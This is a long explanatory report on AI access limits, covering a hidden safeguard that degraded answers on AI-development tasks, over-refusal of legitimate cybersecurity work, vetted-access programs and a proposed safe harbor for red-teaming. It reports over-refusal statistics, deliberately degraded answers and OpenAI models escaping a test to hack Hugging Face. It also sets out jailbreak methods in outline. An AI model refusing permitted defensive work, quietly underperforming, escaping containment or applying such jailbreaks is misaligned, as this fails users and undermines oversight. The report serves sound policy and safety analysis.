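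Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick correction that met one of his main concerns, but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, was glad the restrictions would be visible but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the original policy "a serious mistake" and noted that Anthropic had fixed it within 48 hours.

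A visible limit can also help a company reduce its false positives, because users can report the ones they see. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. When a limit is hidden, a user who gets a bad answer has no particular reason to report a classifier error, so the company has to find more of its mistakes itself.

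Outsiders had little time to study either version of the safeguard. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, records that access to both models was suspended on June 12 because of a US export-control directive.

### What a hidden limit does to a measurement

A hidden limit can distort a test without making the result look wrong. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives a model 200 programming tasks, and the model would normally solve 80% of them. Thirty of the tasks involve training language models, and a hidden limit cuts the success rate on those to 50%.

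| Tasks (invented figures) | Number | Expected successes without the limit | Expected successes with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 170 | 136 | 136 |
| Affected | 30 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 160 (80%) | 151 (75.5%) |

The score falls by 4.5 percentage points, but chance also moves scores. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a success rate of 80% on 200 tasks is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 points. The drop is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and researchers conventionally look for about two before they treat a difference as real. Even an evaluator who knew that the true rate before the drop was 80% would have only about one chance in three of getting a score low enough to meet that standard. Most evaluators would attribute the drop to chance.

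The error could still change a conclusion. If a competing model solved 78% of the tasks, the evaluator would probably rank it first, although the limited model is better when it works normally.

A larger test would not solve the problem. With 2,000 tasks in the same proportions, the standard error shrinks to 0.9 points, and the drop is five times that. But the evaluator doesn't know that the score should have been 80%, so they would just measure 75.5% more precisely and report it as the model's ability.

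The evaluator needs a list of the affected tasks. On those 30 tasks alone, the drop from 80% to 50% is about four standard errors and would be hard to miss. A visible fallback provides the list, so the evaluator can report that the model solved 80% of the tasks it answered itself and give the results for the other 30 separately. Leaving those 30 out would be less satisfactory, because they may be harder or easier than the rest.

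Anthropic's own results show how much safeguards can affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3, a gap of 3.7 points that is close to the one in the example. Anthropic explains that Fable 5 scores slightly lower on some benchmarks because of its safeguards, including the fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could identify the cause because it had both versions, but most outsiders had only Fable 5.

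Andon Labs, an outside group that tests models by having them run a simulated vending business, found that Fable 5 planned to fix prices with competitors. No part of the test triggered a fallback, so the behavior came from the underlying model. Andon Labs could tell this only because Anthropic made the switches visible.

The hidden limit posed a problem for tests of how well AI can do AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed this ability for Anthropic before the launch, using an early version of Mythos 5 and 38 of its hardest software tasks. An evaluator without such an arrangement would have had to use Fable 5, where the limit targeted some of the same skills. When Anthropic tested how much its models could speed up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5 averaged a speedup of about 70 times and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. If a hidden limit had reduced Fable 5 to the level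 of Opus 4.8, a public tester would have reported less than half of the real speedup, and the public would have underestimated the ability that Anthropic cited as its reason for the limit.

### Whether safety research was a target

Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it aimed the limit at safety research. According to the revised card, the classifiers "narrowly target" frontier development and should not affect most AI research. But some safety research uses the same tools as frontier development. For example, to test whether removing dangerous biology texts from the training data makes a model safer, researchers need a pretraining pipeline to train a model on the filtered data. A classifier meant to detect pretraining work could easily flag their requests.

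Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 and Fable 5 refused single requests for help with code that had a clear use in safety research. Both refused less often than any earlier Claude model tested, though Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5. This is good evidence that ordinary safety researchers could get a response, but weak evidence about the hidden limit, because a deliberately poor answer doesn't count as a refusal. To test for that limit, Anthropic would have needed to compare the quality of the two models' code.

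The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5 on longer research tasks. In these tests, the model never completely refused to help with safety research, and it partially refused in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% to 18.1% for three earlier models. These results are encouraging for the underlying model, but they don't show how Fable 5 behaved with its additional safeguards.

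The limit could also have misled people who study the models themselves. Anthropic assesses, among other risks, whether a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. A safety researcher looking for such sabotage in Fable 5 might have found code that was subtly worse than the model could write, on exactly the tasks where sabotage would matter most. The researcher would have had no way to tell whether the cause was a fault in the model or a company policy.

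During development, early prototypes of the technique, which changed the model's capabilities as it ran, caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Anthropic reported these failures under model welfare because the model showed what the company called "apparent distress". The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress, which is reassuring about the most obvious malfunction. But researchers who study how models reason would still have wanted to know which of their samples Anthropic had altered.

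### The safeguard since June

It is unclear whether the classifier for frontier AI development still operates. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and the summary and introduction of the model's *System Card* (2026) describe safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but don't mention one for AI development. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, also mentions safeguards only for those two areas.

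These omissions don't prove that Anthropic removed the safeguard. The company may have just stopped describing a measure that affects few customers. A researcher could check by sending the current model ordinary questions about pretraining. A block from the API would show that the classifier is still running. If none appeared, the researcher would have to rely on Anthropic's promise to make such limits visible.

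## Security researchers, blocked requests and vetted access

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard was visible from the start, but security researchers complained about it within a day of the release. They said the safeguard blocked routine work or handed it to an older model. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer vetted access to security researchers. OpenAI's program has admitted thousands of people, but both programs suit established security teams better than people who work alone.

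### Why the wording is not enough

A programmer might ask a model to scan their company's code for common security flaws in order to fix them. A thief who has stolen the code might make the same request in order to exploit the flaws, and the model would give both the same list. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* to show why an AI company can't always infer a user's purpose from the text of a request.

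Models can also treat identical work differently. The researchers gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, with different introductions, and all three refused one and carried out the other. Because an attacker can lie about the purpose, the researchers want companies to judge the work itself. They would consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise the answer would supply. They would weigh these against how much the answer would help a defender and how often honest users ask for such work. By this standard, the scan contributes little to an attack, while writing a program to exploit each flaw contributes much more.

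An attacker can still split the work into parts that each look minor. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also looking for patterns across requests, but this account-level monitoring can flag honest researchers too.

Some of the best data on wrongly refused requests comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all of their requests have a legitimate purpose. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 of the teams' exchanges with three models from 2024. They counted evasive and uselessly general answers as refusals.

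| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Stating that the user had permission or was a defender | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| Hardening a system (closing off its weak points) | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

The models refused more often when students said they had permission. Students may have been more likely to say so when their request sounded dangerous, which would explain part of the difference. But when the researchers removed the statements and kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves probably caused much of the increase. The paper also reports that the models refused 50% of requests that contained both a suspicious word and a claim of permission, but this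 is weak evidence because the other percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

A user's claim to have permission can be a reason for suspicion. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests come from attackers, and half of the attackers claim to have permission, compared with 6% of honest users. About 64 requests then contain the claim, five of them from attackers. The claim raises the chance that a request is malicious from 1% to about 8%, yet 59 of the 64 requests come from honest users. To tell these users from attackers, the company needs evidence that an attacker can't simply type, such as an identity document or a record of published work.

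### The complaints of June and July

Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). Matt Suiche, who works at a security startup, said in the same article that Fable treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work and downgraded it to Claude Opus 4.8. If so, the safeguard gave people worse help with preventing the flaws it was meant to stop attackers from exploiting. Another researcher said that asking for a code review was enough to trigger the safeguard.

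Suiche suspected that the filter looked for keywords. Anthropic's two-stage classifier is more complicated than that, but even a filter that considers meaning can block harmless requests. Campbell and colleagues tested how well different features predicted a refusal, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suspicious words and claims of permission scored 0.57, while a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models apparently refused requests that were similar in meaning to harmful ones, and advice on writing secure code is similar in meaning to advice on breaking insecure code.

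Suiche also defended Anthropic. He thought it better for a company to catch too many people at launch and relax the safeguards later than to catch too few. A researcher could reasonably accept this for a few weeks, but the complaints continued and extended to other companies. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from several companies' best models. Cisco Talos, a security research group, called this a "safety penalty" and advised organizations to track how often models refuse their requests.

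OpenAI has confirmed part of the complaint. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it acknowledged that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. It also said that researchers had met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it offered only to people it had already approved. These statements are stronger evidence than individual complaints, because OpenAI could see the requests and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

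### Hugging Face and the open-weight models

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To find out what the agent had done, the company needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent the log to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

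Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and none of the stolen passwords in the log had to leave Hugging Face's systems.

The company later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards treated taking an attack program apart to understand it the same way as launching it.

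The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off their usual safeguards to measure what they could do, so they had fewer restrictions than the models Hugging Face first used to investigate them. On July 21, more than a week after the attack began, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had accepted Hugging Face into its vetted-access program.

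The security company LRQA cautions that Hugging Face has a commercial interest in promoting language models. Hugging Face also hosts open-weight models, so it gets good publicity when one of them succeeds where a commercial model failed. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a model of their own ready before an emergency.

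The incident also doesn't show that vetted access would have failed, because neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor Forlini's report mentions an earlier application. In his Schneier on Security essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, security expert Bruce Schneier guessed that the company was probably ineligible because of its French origins. He gives no evidence for this, and the fact that OpenAI quickly admitted Hugging Face to vetted access counts against it.

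Schneier's larger worry was that American restrictions would push defenders toward Chinese models. Hugging Face is a clear example, but one company's emergency doesn't show how many researchers have switched. Hardware also limits who can switch. Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), a news digest, reported one user's view that GLM-5.2 was about as good as the leading commercial models for his work, but noted that few people could run a model of its size themselves. A company with its own servers can switch much more easily than an independent researcher.

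A researcher who switches to an open model no longer risks suspension, but neither does an attacker. Open models can have some safeguards, although Schneier wrote that they can't have any. Meta's Llama 3.3, the open-weight model in the student competition, refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But people who run a model themselves can retrain it to stop refusing, and no company will see what they ask it. When researchers leave a commercial service, its engineers also lose examples they could have used to correct false positives.

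### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's vetted-access program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Individuals, companies and governments can apply. OpenAI verifies their identity and requires them to attest that their work is lawful and authorized. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, reviewers may also ask about an organization's security skills and the tasks it has in mind. They consider how much the applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that probably favors people who already have a reputation.

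Since August there have been two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives members OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that screen other customers' cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to an intrusion. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security research and that refuse much less often. OpenAI tested the difference on a set of advanced requests, many of which would also be useful to an attacker:

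| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 200 such requests, a Blue member would get four answers and an ordinary customer three. Blue removes the outer filters, but the model still refuses because OpenAI trained it to. The test is weak evidence about everyday defensive work, where Blue may help a great deal. But a researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable will get almost nothing from the lower tier.

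Even approved members may not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. They also may not share their access with customers or other outsiders. OpenAI monitors their use, and approval doesn't entitle them to use the models without logging. Since September 1, individual members have needed a physical security key, a small device that makes it much harder for someone else to take over their account.

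A member whose request is still refused can send OpenAI's support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. Some people have had to verify their identity again after losing access, and OpenAI warns that reapplying "does not guarantee approval or restored access".

The contract also carries a financial risk for members. If someone uses a member's credentials in violation of the program's terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the member must cover the costs, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. A large security firm may have insurance for this, but a small nonprofit might reasonably decide not to join.

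OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using the program. OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, mainly for groups such as water utilities, local governments and volunteers who maintain open-source software. The money should help defenders who can't afford the models, though they must still pass the checks.

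### Anthropic's Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. It gave selected companies and organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure important software first. *The Anthropic Fable Mess*, a timeline of the events, records that the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, when Anthropic added 150 organizations in 15 countries.

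Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program. In mid-2026 it was free and offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic explained, but not to Mythos. In October the company divided it into three tiers and included Mythos in all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
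|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

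All applicants must verify their identity and describe their work. Organizations that want Red Team Access also need stricter account security, background checks on staff and evidence of expertise. For a testing firm, this evidence could be a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalog for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and moves existing Glasswing members to that tier.

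When it introduced the tiers, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. It now answers individuals faster but says Red Team reviews are taking more than two weeks because of high demand. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described an early applicant, a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter still called the block "the right call" and suggested that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organization.

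Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a member studying malware in hospital equipment could still set off the biology classifier. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic (2026) also said in a September letter to an approved member that it would continue to block ransomware development, so testers can't use this program to find out whether Claude would write ransomware.

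Anthropic normally requires members to let it store their data, and its staff review automated flags. Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Members whose requests are still wrongly blocked can submit a form, and Anthropic says it reviews the specific block. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies.

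### Who is left out

Both programs serve people who use a model to test other software rather than the model itself. Anthropic's usage policy applies in full to approved members, so they still need the company's permission to bypass Claude's safeguards. OpenAI's policies, which forbid unsolicited safety testing, also still apply. An AI safety researcher could therefore gain vetted access and still risk suspension for jailbreaking.

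Anthropic admits independent researchers only to Defense Access. An individual who finds a flaw and wants to write a full exploit to demonstrate its severity would need Red Team Access, which requires an organization. A small testing firm with no accreditation or CVE credit must be at least a year old and employ two testers with recognized certifications, so two talented graduates starting a firm would have to wait. OpenAI's rules are less restrictive because they open both tiers to individuals, though its reviewers decide how many get in.

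Anthropic's approval covers an organization's own systems and independent bug bounty work but not work for clients, so a consultant needs separate approval for each service, which takes about another week. At OpenAI, a member may test someone else's systems with explicit permission but may not give customers access.

Nobody can join either program anonymously, but some security researchers publish under a pseudonym because they fear legal threats from the companies whose flaws they report. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's program with a bank's checks on its customers, which record what each customer normally does so that the bank can spot anything unusual. Similar checks might flag researchers' legitimate work, which often changes when they find something new.

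Foreign organizations may find it harder to get access. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company turns some organizations away after considering their legal environment and the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The concern about compulsion is reasonable even when the applicant is trustworthy, because a government could force an honest company to share its access. But researchers under such a government can do little to address the concern, because better evidence of their own good character wouldn't change the government's powers.

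Newcomers have the least to show in an application, but they could start with Defense Access or with ordinary models, which Anthropic says are enough for finding flaws in one's own code. Students could also ask their university to apply, though only an administrator of its account can do so. Neither company lists the number of applicants it has rejected on its program page, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate researchers fail the checks.

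### The case for strict gates

The best reason for strict checks is how capable the models are. In November, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber to a select group within Daybreak Red. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same setup. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the top category on its own risk scale.

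Because defenders had access first, Mozilla could begin fixing the Firefox flaws before an attacker with a similar model found them. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone on the same day, an attacker who searched faster could have found the flaws first.

Attackers have also misused models on a large scale. In GTG-1002, an attack cited by Linder and colleagues, users of an AI model concealed their purpose and divided the work into small requests that each contributed little but together gave them a powerful capability. Models can also be dangerous without a malicious user, as when OpenAI's models escaped. Vetting users would not have prevented that escape, which is one reason to keep monitoring approved accounts.

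Schneier makes a more general argument in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Doctors know how to poison people, but very few do, because their long training also teaches them a professional code. AI can give the same ability to someone who never learned that code. The argument supports checking whether users belong to a profession, as both programs partly do. It also explains why the companies worry more about a talented newcomer, who may be honest, than about an established expert.

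In his essay on the OpenAI incident, though, Schneier called attempts to limit access futile. He pointed out that the Czech company Aisle had reproduced Mythos's flaw-finding results with a smaller, cheaper model and better supporting software. He thought any American technical lead was down to a few months. The two essays are compatible, since the danger can be real even if American companies can't contain it.

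A few months could still be valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws. OpenAI describes the time available as a "narrowing window". But access restrictions only give defenders this time if the right ones are approved quickly. A two-week review is tolerable for a planned security test but too slow for a company that has just discovered an intrusion.

### The US government's restriction

The US government briefly imposed a much stricter limit than either company had chosen. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, an export-control order made it illegal to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026), a Peak of Trending blog post, the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality as they connected, so it shut off both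 models for everyone. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed online.

Reports give two reasons for the order. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted the administration. Officials also worried that China could gain access to Mythos. Goniomma summarizes a WIRED report that linked this concern to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that used Mythos through Glasswing and allegedly had ties to China. If that account is right, the government distrusted an organization that Anthropic had vetted.

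Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that the jailbreak made Fable write "proofs of concept", small programs that demonstrate a flaw. Defenders often use them to understand a flaw and check that a repair works. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts meant to support defensive work. She argued that Anthropic could not prevent this without making the model less useful to defenders. But a proof of concept can also save an attacker time, so her description of the prompts doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

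Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restriction. Its organizer, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios, "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." The signers feared that AI companies would remove useful abilities to avoid punishment, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers kept theirs. Anthropic had asked an experienced bug hunter and former government adviser to assess Amazon's findings, and the administration then portrayed this person as a "radical Democrat". Other researchers may hesitate to do such assessments if the work could make them political targets.

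The shutdown was temporary. Anthropic had restored at least some access by July, when Hugging Face was able to try Fable. American companies also continued to release models for security research, which suggests Stamos's prediction was too pessimistic. Schneier believes fear of another government ban keeps companies from opening their best models more widely. That fear may contribute, but it can't be the original reason for the restrictions, because Anthropic limited Mythos two months before the order.

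The government has continued to influence access since the shutdown ended. It takes part in reviewing Specialized Access applications, so it has a say over which organizations, American or foreign, may use Anthropic's models for the most sensitive tests. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, but it has set no target for how long the reviews should take.

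## The 2024 proposal for a safe harbor for AI researchers

Vetted access lets security professionals use an AI model to test other software, but it doesn't let them jailbreak the model itself. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies allow testing of their models by making two promises to good-faith researchers, meaning people who test to find and report flaws and take care to avoid harm. Under a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to take legal action over the research. Under a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend the researcher's account or take other enforcement action against it because of the research.

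The idea came from computer security, where some companies already promised not to sue people who followed published rules when looking for flaws. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged". Longpre and colleagues wanted to extend this protection to tests for any behavior that an AI company's usage policy forbids. It would cover testing whether a chatbot writes hate speech, as well as whether it leaks other users' data.

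An open letter released with the paper made similar requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports over 350 signers. The letter's second request, quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), was for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, partly to keep companies from selecting their own evaluators. Leading AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, so the signers could argue that they were only asking companies to make that work possible.

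### What seven companies offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies, choosing one major AI system from each. Longpre and colleagues graded each policy as meeting a criterion fully, partly or not at all:

| Company (system) | Public API or open model | Deeper access | Researcher access program | Bug bounty | Safe harbor | Describes enforcement | Justifies decisions | Allows appeals |
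|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic (Claude 2) | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection (Inflection-1) | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta (Llama 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney (version 6) | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
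| Cohere (Command) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

"Deeper access" means researchers could see more than the final answer. For example, Meta let them download the whole model, and OpenAI showed them the scores of the five most likely next words.

The last four columns matter most to someone who fears suspension. Only two of their 28 grades are a full yes, which OpenAI and Anthropic received for describing how they enforced their rules. No company fully met the criteria for offering a safe harbor, justifying its decisions or handling appeals.

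Four companies offered partial safe harbors. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This gave researchers little assurance, because the company could change its mind after seeing their findings. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" if the tester reported any forbidden output, but it did not explicitly promise not to sue. OpenAI came closest to a full safe harbor. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, it added "academic model safety research" to the work it protected, but left the limits unclear.

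According to the paper's text, Anthropic had a bug bounty and Google had a safe harbor, but its comparison table marks both as absent. The comparison also covers companies' written policies, not what they did in practice. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. They also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't judge those cases.

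The table soon became outdated. Anthropic, for instance, was handling appeals by the second half of 2024. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) noted that Anthropic had also begun paying for certain jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons, but found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

### Problems that a safe harbor would not solve

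Longpre and colleagues described difficulties besides the fear of losing an account. Researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts they had used. Publishing a prompt lets other researchers confirm the flaw but also lets anyone exploit it. Companies differed so much in how they handled reports, and in whether they replied, that researchers couldn't use one procedure for all of them.

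Refusals were also hard to interpret. A chatbot may fail to answer because a filter blocked the request, the model declined, or the app cut off the answer. A researcher might conclude that a model is safe when only a filter in the app was blocking harmful requests. A business that uses the model without that filter could then find that it answers them. A promise not to suspend the researcher would not prevent this mistake.

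### What the companies would promise

The legal safe harbor would apply to anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's vulnerability disclosure policy (its published rules for testing systems and reporting flaws). Longpre and colleagues drafted it with two American laws in mind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, so the company would declare the research "authorized". Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works, so the company would promise not to sue researchers under it.

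The company would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research, but only for that research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Most important to Longpre and colleagues, the company could not be the sole judge of good faith. A researcher who had followed the rules could defend their claim of good faith in court.

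A company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Producing certain images is a crime in some countries even for a researcher, and Longpre and colleagues asked governments for guidance on such cases. Their original abstract also referred to "indemnifying" research, which usually means covering someone's legal losses. They changed the word to "protecting" when they published the paper at a machine-learning conference that July. The new word is more accurate because their draft promises don't include any money.

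Lawsuits seem a less immediate threat than suspension. As evidence that the legal threat was real, Longpre and colleagues cited OpenAI's allegation that *The New York Times* had tested its model in ways that amounted to hacking. But OpenAI made that allegation while defending itself against a copyright lawsuit by the newspaper. The paper gives no example of an AI company suing someone for red teaming.

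The technical safe harbor is a weaker commitment. Under the draft, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and it could not limit research just because the findings might hurt its interests. It would offer a research access program with independent, timely review and a transparent appeals process. It would also reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized, which implies that some wrongful suspensions would still happen.

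The draft does not clearly require a company to turn off its filters. Red teamers who want to know what the public can get from a model need the filters on anyway. But the promise should rule out the more sensitive filters that Anthropic applies to repeat violators, because those filters penalize the account.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had included. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If a test exposed such data by accident, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

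### How a researcher would use it

Suppose Maya, a doctoral student, wants to know whether a chatbot that refuses to give self-harm instructions in English will give them in Zulu. She plans to send 100 harmful prompts in each language. She'll look to a classifier like someone determined to get the instructions.

Under one version of the technical safe harbor, Maya's university reviews her plan in advance and lets her use an API key that the company has issued to the university for research. When the classifier flags her prompts, the company can see that they came through this key and leave the account open. If Maya used the key to run a scam, the university would be responsible. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that the University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

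The alternative is an independent review after a suspension. To make this review easier, Longpre and colleagues suggested that researchers register their work in advance. Maya fills out a form with her name, API key, university, research topic and schedule, and lists the forbidden subjects she intends to test. When the classifier flags her, the company looks up the form and checks three things:

- whether she belongs to a recognized research institution
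- whether her prompts match the topics and dates on the form
- whether there is any evidence that she broke the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early

If a registered researcher passes the check, the company can exempt her from enforcement. If it still has concerns, it can suspend her and explain its reasons to her supervisor. Researchers who haven't registered don't get this check.

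Now suppose that in the third week Maya adds prompts about poisoning someone else, and the company suspends her account because they weren't on her form. She appeals, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the company may ask her department whether it stands by the work. The reviewer accepts that the new prompts were a reasonable extension of the study and restores her account. Longpre and colleagues suggested a time limit of about 30 days for appeals, so she could lose a month even though she wins. With her university vouching for her, she could have asked it to approve the new prompts first.

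Registration could also affect her results. The company would know what she planned to test and from which account, so it could improve its Zulu safeguards before she began. That would help users, but her study would then overstate how safe the chatbot had been. An independent body could prevent this by keeping the form sealed until the company flagged her account.

### Whether the argument holds

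The case for a safe harbor depends on outsiders finding flaws that company staff miss. There is good evidence that they find serious ones. Zheng-Xin Yong, who co-wrote the proposal, had shown with colleagues in 2023 that prompts in less common languages could jailbreak GPT-4. Other researchers had used companies' own customization services to remove models' safeguards. A published discovery shows at least that the company hadn't fixed the flaw, though it may have known about it.

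*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports the same point. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that one of them had tested four leading models and found in two of the models tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful requests. The jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public, so the companies could have tried them too.

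Even with a safe harbor, outside testers with ordinary accounts can't see what happens inside a company. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in Fortune that the public knew about the hacking failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 only because the companies disclosed them. Account holders protected by a safe harbor would not have uncovered those incidents.

The evidence that fear of suspension reduces outside testing is weaker. It comes mostly from informal discussions held by Longpre and colleagues, who acknowledged that these left out people who had avoided such research. They also cited a news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue them. This shows that a company's hostility can end research projects, but those researchers feared a lawsuit rather than suspension.

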